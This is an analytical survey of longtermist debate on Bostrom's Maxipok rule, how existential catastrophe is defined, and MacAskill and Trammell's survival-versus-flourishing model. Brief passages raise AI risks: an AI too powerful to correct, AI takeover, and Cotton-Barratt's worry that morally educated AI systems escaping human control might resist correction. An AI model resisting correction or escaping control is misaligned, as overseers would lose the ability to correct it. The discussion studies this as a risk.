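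The essay drew a long discussion on LessWrong. The site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the dangers of advanced AI, worried that Beckstead's argument was too abstract. He wrote that Maxipok rests on both astronomical waste and features of the actual risks, which create "ubiquitous threshold effects" that define "okayness". The most obvious threshold effect, which goes back to Parfit, is that killing the last thousand people is much worse than killing the seven billion before them.

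Yudkowsky's main example was an AI far more intelligent than any human. If such a system has stable goals and improves itself, it eventually becomes too powerful for anyone to correct, and its goals determine what happens from then on. Yudkowsky hoped its builders would give it an indirect goal, which was roughly to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and then act on the answer. An AI with that goal could find its own way to a very good future and undo any bad legacy from earlier times, so making its builders slightly nicer people would gain little. But he expected value to drop off very fast if the builders fell short, and he called the whole thing a pass-fail test. He thought the mistakes that people imagine leading to a flawed utopia would kill everyone instead.

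This is a much fuller argument for two clusters than Bostrom's half-sentence, because it gives reasons why futures above the threshold would be about equally good and why few would lie just below it. It also depends on one AI gaining control of the future and having goals that are either good enough or fatal. Beckstead replied that his essay answered Bostrom's papers, and that he had not tried to evaluate Yudkowsky's case for working on AI. He agreed that such thresholds were important possibilities, but he also took seriously futures in which power stays spread among many actors in markets or democracies, and scenarios that nobody had thought of yet. More gradual changes might matter a great deal in those cases.

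Yudkowsky also argued that if at least one effort to reduce existential risk beats the best broad alternative, we can in practice discard every other consideration and compare projects only by their effect on existential risk. This does not follow, because a project that reduces risk and also improves the future could be better than either. Suppose the best project aimed only at reducing risk is worth 10 and the best one aimed only at improving the quality of the future is worth 8. A third project might be worth 6 through lower risk and 7 through a better future, or 13 in all. Under Yudkowsky's method, it would score only 6 and lose to the first project. One participant made the same objection in general terms, writing that the ripple effects on other trajectory changes are not negligible.

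People could accept Beckstead's framework without favoring broad strategies. Another commenter thought that superintelligent AI was a uniquely foreseeable source of lasting trajectory change, and that almost all of our influence on the far future must therefore come through how people develop it. On that view, targeted work on AI could be the best way to change the trajectory.

### A test with four conditions

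A different commenter argued that people focus on extinction because it is the one thing that nobody can undo. Our descendants will be far more capable than we are and can change anything else they dislike. Changes to the English language, the American political system or the New York subway will be as irrelevant in five thousand years as the affairs of Old Kingdom Egypt are now. A tyranny that enforced its own constitution with unbeatable technology might last, but Bostrom's definition already counts that as an existential catastrophe. The commenter challenged Beckstead to name a change that met four conditions:

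- The future society can never reverse it, even when reversing it would be a good idea.
- The loss is significant, even in comparison with extinction.
- It does not amount to extinction or near-extinction, and so is not an existential risk.
- We can influence it at least as predictably as we can influence existential risk.

Beckstead first answered that values and religions were plausible cases of path dependence. He quoted the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that base-ten arithmetic, the English language or the Windows operating system might conceivably last for trillions of years. The commenter called this preposterous, and Beckstead retreated to the weaker claim that such things might shape what comes later without surviving in their present form. On the fourth condition, he said that predictability was the wrong requirement, since his essay had recommended broad strategies because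 smaller trajectory changes are hard to foresee. The commenter also asked for numbers. Beckstead had none, but he replied that he knew of no organization working on existential risk whose cost-effectiveness anyone had estimated uncontroversially, even to within a factor of a hundred.

After rereading the thread, Beckstead apologized for being defensive. He now said that people worry more about extinction because we can expect later generations to detect and repair most flaws in civilization, provided they have the right values and are roughly on the right track. He thought very specific standards would very plausibly have no lasting effect. He agreed with another participant that a drift in values was a plausible example, and tentatively offered three more.

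The first concerns wealth. Early in an advanced civilization's expansion, a market might divide up resources according to what each person already owns. If those who would spend their share on valuable things are relatively poor, fewer resources ever go to valuable things. If only their spending produces value, and they end up with 20% of all resources instead of 25%, the future loses a fifth of the value it could have had. The loss could be permanent because the people with the power to change the division don't want to. Beckstead thought it might be possible to improve the outcome without changing anyone's values.

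His next example was a constitution that inefficiently favours some groups and that only a large supermajority can amend. Reform never gets enough support, so the future stays some fraction worse than it could have been. This explains how a bad rule can outlive the people who wrote it, but not why nobody would overthrow or replace the constitution over millions of years.

Beckstead's last example was a technical standard adopted early and not worth the effort of replacing, as may be true of US customary units. He thought that only an extremely small fraction of the possible value could be lost in any one case, though there might be many such cases across technology, government and social norms. He said he had no quantitative arguments for any of this and saw no clear way to develop them.

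### How much confidence the rule needs

Beckstead had shown that step 5 needs support that Bostrom's papers do not provide, but not that step 5 is false. To show that, he would have needed to identify at least one achievable, lasting improvement worth more than the best available reduction in risk. He gave examples of how a flaw might persist but did not estimate how likely that is or what it would take to prevent it. In the dissertation, he called reducing existential risk potentially the most attractive way of shaping the far future, because it works even if we know very little about what that future will be like.

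He is right to demand high confidence in convergence, but how high depends on the projects available. Suppose the foundation with two projects is 90% sure that every surviving civilization will end up near the best possible future whatever anyone does. Its 1% improvement then makes a difference in only one case in ten, so that project's value drops from 0.02 to 0.002, and lowering the chance of extinction, at 0.01, becomes the better choice. But if the improvement had one chance in five of succeeding instead of one in 50, its value would still be 0.02 after this reduction, and it would be the better choice. So even someone fairly sure of convergence can't safely ignore other trajectory changes.

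*Beyond Existential Risk* takes Bostrom's remark to mean that any civilization good enough to achieve, for example, 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90% of it. That is a strong claim, and Bostrom gave no argument for such convergence in the e-mail. Yudkowsky gave reasons for a similar claim, but only for futures that a single superintelligent AI controls.

The exchange also didn't settle how large a loss has to be to count as drastic. Beckstead remarked that a loss significant in comparison with extinction would be an existential catastrophe by definition. If so, any example that met the commenter's second condition would count as an existential risk rather than an alternative to one, so no example could pass the test. But the loss of a fifth of the future's value in the wealth example is surely significant, and few people would call it the drastic destruction of humanity's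 potential.

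## 2014 to 2024: what counts as an OK outcome

Maxipok treats every outcome that avoids existential catastrophe as OK, so the definition of existential catastrophe determines which outcomes count as OK. Bostrom's 2013 definition refers to a "permanent and drastic" loss of potential, but it did not say how much potential must be lost, and it did not cover losses that are probably permanent but might not be. Over the next decade, a few philosophers at Oxford tried to fill these gaps, and they made good progress on permanence but much less on the size of the loss.

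### A dictatorship with a way out

The simplest definition of existential catastrophe counts only extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, liked its clarity but described a case in which it places the catastrophe too late. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everybody dies. Most of the loss occurs when the regime takes power, because from then on extinction is only a matter of time.

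If a regime takes over and humanity has no chance of escape, Bostrom's definition correctly identifies the takeover as the existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord then considered the same case with a slight chance of escape. If this takeover does not count as an existential catastrophe, the term excludes just the kind of event that people worried about existential risk want to prevent. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the supposedly permanent loss turns out to be temporary. The problem, they wrote, is that "potential isn't binary".

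Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed instead that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth 0, and the chance of escape is 5%. The takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 5, so it is an existential catastrophe whether or not anyone escapes later. If the regime then closes the last way out, expected value falls from 5 to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe. If people do escape, expected value rises from 5 back to 100. They called such a rise an *existential eucatastrophe*, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, and called the chance of one *existential hope*. The origin of life may have been an early existential eucatastrophe.

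This definition handles the dictatorship well but fits awkwardly with Maxipok. Once the regime is in power, an existential catastrophe has already happened, so no later outcome is OK. Read literally, the rule gives the resistance no reason to prefer escape to surrender, although escape is worth 95. To avoid this, a follower of Maxipok would have to ignore past catastrophes each time they applied the rule. Even then, the rule would treat the takeover and the loss of the last chance to escape as the same kind of event, though the first destroys 95 units of expected value and the second destroys 5.

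Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised people to say "extinction risk" when that is all they mean, because the phrase needs no explanation. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* lists the difference between existential catastrophe and extinction among distinctions that are arguably obvious but often overlooked.

### What "potential" could mean

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, returned to the idea of potential, defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He sorted catastrophes by what the world gets locked into, whereas Bostrom's four classes depend on whether humanity reaches technological maturity. Ord's categories are a world without humans, a world without civilization, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". The last phrase suggests that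 a future must have very low value to count as a dystopia. A civilization stuck at 30% of the best it could have achieved has lost a great deal, but few people would say it had little or no value.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asked what "potential" would have to mean for such definitions to work. One candidate, which Ord had considered in a note, is the value of the best future that remains possible. But almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity exactly as it was. More realistically, a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would remove nearly all of the expected value without making the best possible future any worse.

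Ord also considered defining potential as the value we could expect if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves rejected this because many of the scenarios that worry people are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to act that well. A calculation that assumes ideal behaviour leaves out the permanent dictatorship. She concluded that potential makes sense only as expected value, and that it would be less confusing to call it "expected value".

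### Greaves's definition

Greaves herself would call an event an existential catastrophe if it permanently removes a large fraction of humanity's expected value. To measure the fraction, she compared the loss with what humanity would lose by going extinct immediately but painlessly. In symbols, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X]),

where V is the value of the future, X is immediate painless extinction, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggested 90% for α and thought 50% would also be reasonable. She did not mind the vagueness, because the concept itself is vague. But her benchmark picks out very bad events only if premature extinction would be enormously bad. Someone who doubts this, perhaps because of what humans do to other animals, would need a different benchmark.

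Greaves used expected value because the actual consequences of an act can have almost nothing to do with its character. Suppose you help somebody across the road, which changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later one of their descendants founds a permanent tyranny. Under a definition based on actual consequences, your help was an existential catastrophe. Greaves found this a little strange, because nobody could have known and refusing to help might equally have led to disaster, but she did not think it was clearly wrong.

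The phrase "if C" can also be read in two ways. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship is permanent, but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. Then the public finds out. If we ask how bad things look once we learn C, the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe, because expectations collapse. Greaves preferred to ask what the discovery would *cause*. It causes no loss of this kind, because the regime was already permanent, so the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery was only evidence of it. She did not think that counting the discovery as a catastrophe would lead anyone to waste money, since you cannot make people less likely to discover bad news about the regime without also making them less likely to discover good news.

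Her condition that the loss be permanent means that the definition, taken strictly, does not cover everything as bad as extinction. Greaves imagined a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all in unmitigated torment. They leave no descendants, and after 2200 life returns to normal. With enough victims, this could be as bad as extinction, but the loss is not spread across the whole future. She thought it might be worth excluding such cases to keep attention on realistic ones. Maxipok would then count the sadist's century as an OK outcome, though this matters little if the case is as unrealistic as Greaves believed.

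### Thirty per cent of the best

None of these definitions specifies how large the loss must be, and the threshold can change which project Maxipok recommends. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a permanent lock-in 30, a freer but flawed future 70, and the best feasible future 100. The chances are currently 20% for extinction, 30% for the lock-in, 30% for the flawed future and 20% for the best one, so the expected value is 50.

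A foundation can afford one of three projects. *Shelter* moves two percentage points of probability from extinction to the lock-in. *Unlock* moves three points from the lock-in to the flawed future, and *Refine* moves five points from the flawed future to the best one. The table shows the chance of an OK outcome if a future must be worth at least 10, 50 or 90 to count as OK.

| Project | OK means at least 10 | OK means at least 50 | OK means at least 90 | Expected value |
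|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50 |
| Shelter | 82% | 50% | 20% | 50.6 |
| Unlock | 80% | 53% | 20% | 51.2 |
| Refine | 80% | 50% | 25% | 51.5 |

If the line for an OK outcome is set at 10, the lock-in counts as OK, and following Maxipok means choosing Shelter, the project that adds the least expected value. If the line is at 50, the lock-in is a catastrophe and the choice becomes Unlock. At 90, the flawed future is also a catastrophe, so Unlock would only replace one catastrophe with another, and the choice becomes Refine.

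Greaves's formula gives another answer because it compares the lock-in with the value expected beforehand instead of with the best feasible future. The lock-in reduces expected value from 50 to 30, a loss of 40%. This is below both thresholds she suggested, 50% and 90%, so the lock-in is not an existential catastrophe on either, although it loses 70% of the best feasible value. If expected value had been 80, the same lock-in would lose 62.5% of it and would be a catastrophe at the 50% threshold. If expected value had been 15, the lock-in would double it and might count as a eucatastrophe.

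This is a sensible way to describe events, since whether something is a disaster depends on what would have happened otherwise, but it is an awkward way to decide which outcomes are OK. A more pessimistic forecast lowers the standard, so a follower of Maxipok who becomes pessimistic enough will stop trying to prevent a lock-in that used to count as a catastrophe. Yet moving one percentage point of probability from the lock-in to the best future adds 0.7 to expected value whatever the forecast.

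### The trouble with a high line and a low one

With a low threshold for an OK outcome, Maxipok is a clear and distinctive rule to keep civilization going and out of the very worst states. But it then treats a future worth 30 and one worth 100 as equally good.

A high line brings those differences back in. But if any future worth less than 90 is a catastrophe, almost any lasting improvement to values, constitutions or the distribution of wealth could count as reducing existential risk. Anyone applying the rule has to estimate how each project changes the chance of a nearly ideal civilization, which is most of the work Maxipok was supposed to save. Bostrom complained in 2013 that Beckstead had weakened the principle towards "do what is best", and a high line weakens Bostrom's own rule in the same way. Under the rule, there would also be no benefit in moving five percentage points of probability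 from extinction to the flawed future, although this adds 3.5 to expected value, more than any project in the table.

The high line also erases the difference between preventing disasters and pursuing enormous gains. In a simple model Greaves described, S is some achievement that would make the future far better, though even the future without S is far better than extinction. Suppose the future is worth 100 with S and 10 without it, and the two are equally likely. The expected value is then 55, and failing to achieve S loses 45 of that, or 82%. With the threshold at 50%, that loss is an existential catastrophe, even though civilization carries on and nothing terrible need happen. Working to bring S about therefore both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. Greaves noted that people might resist calling this a catastrophe if it consists only of something never happening,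 such as humanity never settling space. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already drawn a similar conclusion from Bostrom's definition, which they read as comparing us with the most optimistic future we could reach.

Dichotomy, the two-cluster assumption, would remove the dilemma. If every likely future were worth less than 5 or more than 95, drawing the line for an OK outcome at 10, 50 or 90 would sort them the same way, and nobody would need to argue about what "drastic" means. The more probability falls between 5 and 95, the more the choice of line matters.

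The term "OK outcome" may hide how much OK futures differ in value. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that assumptions which started as heuristics have become fixed in the terms longtermists use, and that this steers people away from expected-value analysis. "OK outcome" fits this complaint well, because asking only whether a future is OK ignores how good it is.

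### Several lines instead of one

Another approach to the problem is to use more than two categories. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, sorted futures into seven classes and estimated how likely each was in several scenarios. Many of the class labels came from his colleague Rob Bensinger. The table gives Soares's estimates for a scenario he considered unrealistic, in which humanity never builds superintelligent AI or greatly increases human intelligence, and no aliens interfere. The percentages are converted from the odds he gave.

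| Class | What it means | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | Loses more than 5%, but is at least as good as glorious, merely human civilizations throughout the reachable universe | 68% |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than that, but no worse than an empty universe, with plenty of conscious experience | 7% |
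| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | about 0% |

Soares warned that these numbers were rough, unstable and off the cuff. He gave an 82% chance to a utopia of one kind or the other, which most people would call a splendid result. Yet he thought that ending up in this scenario would be a huge tragedy compared with how good the future could be, because limits on intelligence would close off a huge fraction of the potential value. "Weak Utopia" therefore covers a very wide range, from just under 95% of the best future's value to a much smaller share.

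Suppose, for illustration, that a Weak Utopia is worth 10, a Strong Utopia 100 and everything else 0. Humanity can either give up superintelligence for good, with the chances in the table, or build it, with a 50% chance of a Strong Utopia and a 50% chance of a worthless universe. The expected value is about 21 for giving it up and 50 for building it. But someone who follows Maxipok and counts both utopias as OK would give it up, because that gives an 82% chance of an OK outcome instead of 50%.

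In 2022, Soares thought success was much less likely than failure. He expected that a superintelligence built with the methods and understanding of the time would by default turn the reachable universe into a wasteland. He wanted humanity to delay until it knew how to do better. But he opposed abstaining forever, partly because he put the odds at 4 to 1 that a humanity without superintelligence would eventually fall to aliens or their machines. He ranked four kinds of future from best to worst: one guided by what humans would want on reflection, one run by unaided humans, one run by a random alien species, and one run by a misaligned AI. He guessed that value drops by a large factor at each step, so either of the middle two would avoid the worst outcome but still lose most of the value of the best.

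### Cotton-Barratt's second target

Cotton-Barratt returned to the subject in 2024 with *Beyond Maxipok*. He roughly accepted that the most important futures fall into two clusters, worthless *non-futures* and *great* ones, but still thought that avoiding catastrophe was only part of the task. He suggested that the few futures worth a sizeable fraction of a great one would mostly come from a universe divided between different groups. He thought trade would make these futures less likely and set them aside, but saw them as the obvious place to extend the analysis.

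On his account, the great futures are separate from the rest because they need a process that reliably makes good decisions. If 20 decisions must go right and each has an even chance, the chance that all 20 do is about one in a million. A civilization that gets each decision right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of getting them all right.

Cotton-Barratt also needed a reason to think great futures would be about equally good. He "mostly" believed that sufficiently good moral reasoning converges on similar answers, and he expected different civilizations to have roughly similar amounts of resources. He added that it would be enough to assume that, even if good processes reach different answers, we may have no reason today to prefer one to another.

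He describes two horizons that limit what we can influence. The *planning horizon*, usually less than 20 years away, is how far ahead we can prepare for specific events. Between it and the *foresight horizon*, we can still act through broad, unspecific plans. After the foresight horizon, our actions can have predictable effects only through states that the world is unlikely to leave, such as extinction.

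He then proposed a second state of this kind, *good reflective governance*, in which the future is controlled by a process with good enough reasoning, and a good enough starting point, to eventually reach something great. Such a process would tend to last, because its decision-makers would want their successors to be at least as good at making decisions and would try to avoid major traps. This resembles the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity works out its values before making irreversible choices. But Cotton-Barratt was not sure that reflection would be a separate phase, since new questions might keep arising far into the future.

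The second target matters even to someone who believes that outcomes fall into two clusters. Let *s* be the chance that civilization reaches the foresight horizon without an existential catastrophe, and *g* the chance that a civilization that does so comes under good reflective governance. If a great future is worth 100 and everything else about 0, expected value is 100 × *s* × *g*. With *s* at 70% and *g* at 50%, that is 35. Raising *s* by one percentage point gives 35.5, and raising *g* by one point gives 35.7, so a foundation that looked only at *s* would miss the slightly better opportunity.

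A defender of Maxipok can reply that a surviving civilization that ends up with almost no value has also suffered an existential catastrophe, so raising *g* was always part of the rule. (Defenders made a related point about harmful lock-ins in 2026.) This is correct if existential catastrophe is defined broadly enough, but a foundation would still need to estimate both chances to decide whether to work on survival or on governance.

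Cotton-Barratt had serious doubts about how to pursue his second target. He admitted that we do not understand good reflective governance very well, and he had only an intuition that the range of starting points that lead to a great future is not tiny. A thoughtful AI that cares only about paperclips, or a reflective dictatorship that misses what is valuable, could be just as stable as good reflective governance and would probably lead to a merely fine or bad future. He worried that people trying to set up good governance now might leave out something essential. He worried less about extra ingredients, because a good process could discard most of them, though a few might corrupt it.

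For these reasons he thought it would be premature to aim for good reflective governance within the next couple of decades. He recommended more research into what it requires, and a general shift in society towards truth-seeking, cooperation, sincerity and moral action. This is close to Beckstead's broad strategy and has the same weakness, which is that nobody knows how much any given effort changes *g*. The gain of 0.7 from one extra point is useful only if someone can tell what would produce that point and what resources it would take. Forethought later outlined a similar aim, which it called "viatopia". It provisionally suggested that this could include keeping many futures possible and designing collective deliberation so that better arguments win over time.

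In a companion post, *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, Cotton-Barratt applied the idea to AI. He prioritized systems that could negotiate on people's behalf, help with philosophical questions, or act as trustworthy witnesses so that rivals could make agreements without revealing secrets. He preferred such tools to a single controlling intelligence, and thought a solution coordinated among 100,000 people would be better than one coordinated among 100.

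He was much less sure about giving AI systems a moral education as a backup, so that if they escaped human control they might still work out the right thing to do. His main worry was that moral motives could make the systems harder to control, for instance if they concluded that morality required them to resist correction. Such a project could both raise *g* and lower *s*. He had considered the idea for a couple of years without deciding whether it was good or bad.

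## 2025 to 2026: weighing survival against the quality of the future

A project that improves humanity's later decisions but makes survival less likely is worth doing only if the gain outweighs the loss, and comparing the two requires a common measure. In August 2025, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell offered one in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), a companion to a series of essays called Better Futures. They approximated the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers:

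EV ≈ S × F.

S stands for *surviving*, the chance that nothing happens this century to guarantee a future of almost no value. F stands for *flourishing*, the expected value of the future if humanity survives in this sense, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

### Multiplying survival by flourishing

MacAskill and Trammell measured value by the difference that Earth-originating intelligent life makes to the universe, so extinction is worth 0. The best feasible future is worth 1 and sits at the 99.99th percentile of your own estimates, so you give only a 1 in 10,000 chance to anything better. A future whose value is within a thousandth of 0 counts as near-worthless.

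The expected value of the future is roughly the chance that we survive this century times the value of the future if we do, because its value if we don't is roughly 0. A full calculation would also multiply by the chance that civilization survives the centuries after this one. MacAskill and Trammell left this factor out because they assumed that nobody today can change it, which makes it the same for every action being compared.

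They illustrated the model with an 80% chance of surviving and a flourishing score of 10%. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 8% of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would instead raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising the flourishing score from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as making survival certain, since 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.1.

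The factor of 36 is the product of two ratios, 8 and 4.5. Raising S by one percentage point adds a 1% chance of a future worth only 0.1, for a gain of 0.001. Raising F by one point improves a future that has an 80% chance of happening, for a gain of 0.008, or eight times as much. F also has 4.5 times as much room to improve, because it is 90 points short of its ceiling while S is only 20 points short.

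In general, perfect survival adds F × (1 − S) and perfect flourishing adds S × (1 − F). The second gain is larger whenever S is larger than F. The table shows both gains for the illustration and for three other pairs of inputs, which MacAskill and Trammell chose to span what they considered a reasonable range.

| S | F | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
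| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell leaned towards the higher ratios and settled on a factor of about 100. The ratios range from 2 to nearly 10,000, depending on guesses about S and F. They compare only the sizes of the two problems, so they would be the same even if nobody had any idea how to raise F.

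### Guesses about the inputs

The case for a high S rests on published estimates of risk. MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* (2025), a LessWrong post announcing the series, cited estimates for extinction this century of about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of forecasters with strong track records. It also cited Ord's estimate of 16% for existential catastrophe of every kind. One reader thought the optimism about survival was wildly misplaced. The reader said that, in their experience, people who work on controlling advanced AI become more pessimistic the longer they think about it, and that professional forecasters have spent far less time on the problem.

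MacAskill replied that the argument requires much less optimism than that. If F is 10%, flourishing is the larger problem as long as existential risk is below 90%. He conceded that the argument weakens as risk rises. At a risk of 50%, perfect flourishing adds nine times as much value as perfect survival, but at 80% it adds only 2.25 times as much.

Some people do put the risk that high. Tremlett (2025) hosted a written debate, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, in which Greg Colbourn, an advocate of a global pause on advanced AI, estimated a 90% chance of extinction this century unless governments enforce a moratorium. In the same debate, MacAskill's co-author Fin Moorhouse put the chance of extinction far below 1%. Part of this gap comes from what counts as extinction. Moorhouse estimated the chance that all Earth-originating intelligent life disappears,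 and he counted AI systems that outlive humanity as survivors. Colbourn thought such systems probably would not matter morally. S in the 2025 model is closer to Colbourn's question, because a takeover by AI that produces nothing of value counts as not surviving.

The reader who doubted the odds of survival later agreed with much of MacAskill's clarified argument but still expected survival and flourishing to go together. This reader thought that if humanity solves the problem of controlling AI, it will probably get a near-optimal future, and if it fails, everyone dies. If S is 0.5 and F is 0.9, perfect survival adds 0.45 and perfect flourishing adds only 0.05, which reverses MacAskill's comparison. A pessimist about AI who thinks F is 0.1 can accept his conclusion, but someone who expects survivors to create a near-optimal future cannot. How high F is depends on whether surviving societies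 would converge on good values, trade with one another or split the universe between them, and on how value grows with resources.

### When danger and dysfunction go together

S and F are separate numbers in the formula, but the same circumstances may affect both. MacAskill and Trammell imagined a world equally likely to be well run or badly run, without anyone knowing which. In the well-run world, F is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run one, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%, as in the original illustration.

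If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they are in the badly run world, because such catastrophes are 19 times as common there. The expected value of the future they saved is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%. MacAskill and Trammell concluded that raising S is about five times less valuable than it first appears.

The size of this discount depends on how much the project reduces risk in each world. Removing all the risk in both worlds adds 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.38 × 0.01 = 0.0038, about a fifth of the 0.02 in the original calculation. But a project that cut the risk by one percentage point in each world would add 0.001, the same as the simple model gives for a one-point increase in S. The discount therefore applies only to work that reduces risk more where catastrophes are more likely.

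There could also be a connection in the opposite direction. Great intelligence may take less computing power to produce than people think. AI would then become dangerous sooner, but a surviving civilization could also create more value with the same computers. Successful work on AI risk would be evidence that we live in that world, where survival is worth more. MacAskill and Trammell thought this effect was probably weaker than the first, but called the question debatable.

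They gave another reason why preventing human extinction might achieve less than it seems, which is that another civilization might produce some of the value that humanity would have produced. Other species have hundreds of millions of years left on Earth to evolve intelligence and culture, and the two authors thought it more likely than not that one would build a civilization if only humans died out. They also gave roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if no Earth-originating civilization did. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, was more doubtful that another species on Earth would replace us. He said in the symposium that human-style technological culture may be an evolutionary accident that other lineages would be unlikely to repeat.

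### What counts as surviving

MacAskill and Trammell set a very low threshold for survival. A future that achieves 1% of the best feasible value counts as having survived. They argued that this matches how people use the term "existential catastrophe". MacAskill acknowledged in *Supplement* (2026), a repost of the paper, that the threshold has some odd results. Some AI takeovers and human coups reduce S while others reduce F, depending on how much value is left afterwards. Futures with astronomical amounts of suffering count against F, because their value is far below 0. He and Trammell had considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but found that boundary too blurred.

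The choice of line can decide whether the argument counts against Maxipok. *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (2026), by Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous writer who works for Forethought, uses a simple model to defend the case for flourishing. In the model, humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct. If it survives, it has a 10% chance of a near-best future, and otherwise gets a future 1% as good. With the low line, S is 0.9 and F is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, so perfect flourishing adds about 74 times as much as perfect survival.

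But nearly every future in this example is worth either almost nothing or almost everything. Anyone who considers losing 99% of possible value drastic will count the futures worth 1% as existential catastrophes. The chance of an OK outcome is then 9%, and a follower of Maxipok would put nearly all their effort into turning the poor futures into near-best ones, as Bentham's Bulldog recommends. The example is a good reason to look beyond extinction, but it doesn't count against Maxipok.

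An F of about 0.1 could also be the average of futures spread evenly between 0 and 20% of the best feasible value, with no natural dividing line. S × F is the same in both cases because F is only an average. To challenge Maxipok itself, critics need to know how the futures are distributed.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Many people who try to do the most good compare problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability. In a version that Cotton-Barratt made precise, multiplying these three factors gives the good that an extra dollar does. Scale is the good done by solving 1% of the problem, and it is the only one of the three that the factor of 36 measures. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that 1% more resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases the resources already there, so an extra $10,000 is a 1% increase for a field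 with a budget of $1 million but a 0.01% increase for one with $100 million.

On neglectedness, MacAskill and Trammell argued that most people strongly want to stay alive, and will demand protection as dangers become obvious. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million when it evaluates regulations. For a population of roughly 340 million, reducing the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points is therefore worth

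$10 million × 340 million × 0.001 = $3.4 trillion.

Forethought put the figure at over $1 trillion. Nobody expects the government to spend that much, but MacAskill and Trammell took it as a sign of how much demand might follow a few frightening events. They saw no comparable demand for putting distant star systems to their best use, and guessed that flourishing was 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival. Bentham's Bulldog informally counted around ten people working specifically on a near-best long-run future. The count left out people whose work, such as campaigning for justice, might help bring about such a future without aiming at it.

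Participants in Tremlett's symposium had already questioned the use of the $10 million figure. Christopher Clay pointed out that governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease, and suspected that the figure reflects a wish to avoid blame more than what the public wants. Tremlett thought officials had designed it for choosing among ordinary investments, so applying it to extinction made little sense. Both points weaken the trillion-dollar estimate, but the contrast still holds as long as people care more about their own deaths than about how anyone uses other star systems.

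Tyler John, a philanthropic adviser, raised a more troublesome point. On what he called a cynical and oversimplified view, people who try to change the long-run trajectory are trying to gain power over the future for their own values, and powerful people already compete fiercely for power. John therefore thought that neglectedness was a reason to favour changes that would redistribute power only later, since these would not threaten anyone who wants power now. If he is right, efforts to set the rules for distant galaxies may be neglected, while anyone trying to influence who controls the first very powerful AI systems will have many rivals.

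MacAskill and Trammell conceded that if the case for working on flourishing fails, it is probably because progress is too hard to make. A lack of interest makes a cause neglected, but it also makes allies hard to find. People may even oppose the work, for example if granting legal rights to AI systems would be right but would disadvantage people alive today. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for research on AI alignment, whereas rules for space or for the treatment of digital minds usually need governments to agree. Some of these questions will also arise only after AI has transformed the world, when early work may prove irrelevant and AI systems may be able to do the research far better. Building a new field takes years, so they thought the work looked more promising if artificial general intelligence was at least three years away.

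They also had reasons for hope. Ten years earlier, they had been very sceptical that anyone could make progress on AI takeover, but research and new organizations had since turned it into a field with dozens of places to work. They suggested starting with small versions of the later problems. For instance, lawmakers will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids, and their decisions might set precedents for other stars.

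A more abstract argument limits how much tractability is likely to vary between problems. Suppose that doubling the resources for a typical problem solves 10% of it, and that each further doubling solves another 10%. If a problem is ten times less tractable, each doubling solves 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the original resources. If it is ten times more tractable, a single doubling solves it. Problems at either extreme should be rare, so MacAskill and Trammell expected most problems that are tractable at all to fall within about a factor of 100 of one another. The argument doesn't apply to problems on which progress is impossible, and flourishing would be one of these if improvements to it fade within a few centuries.

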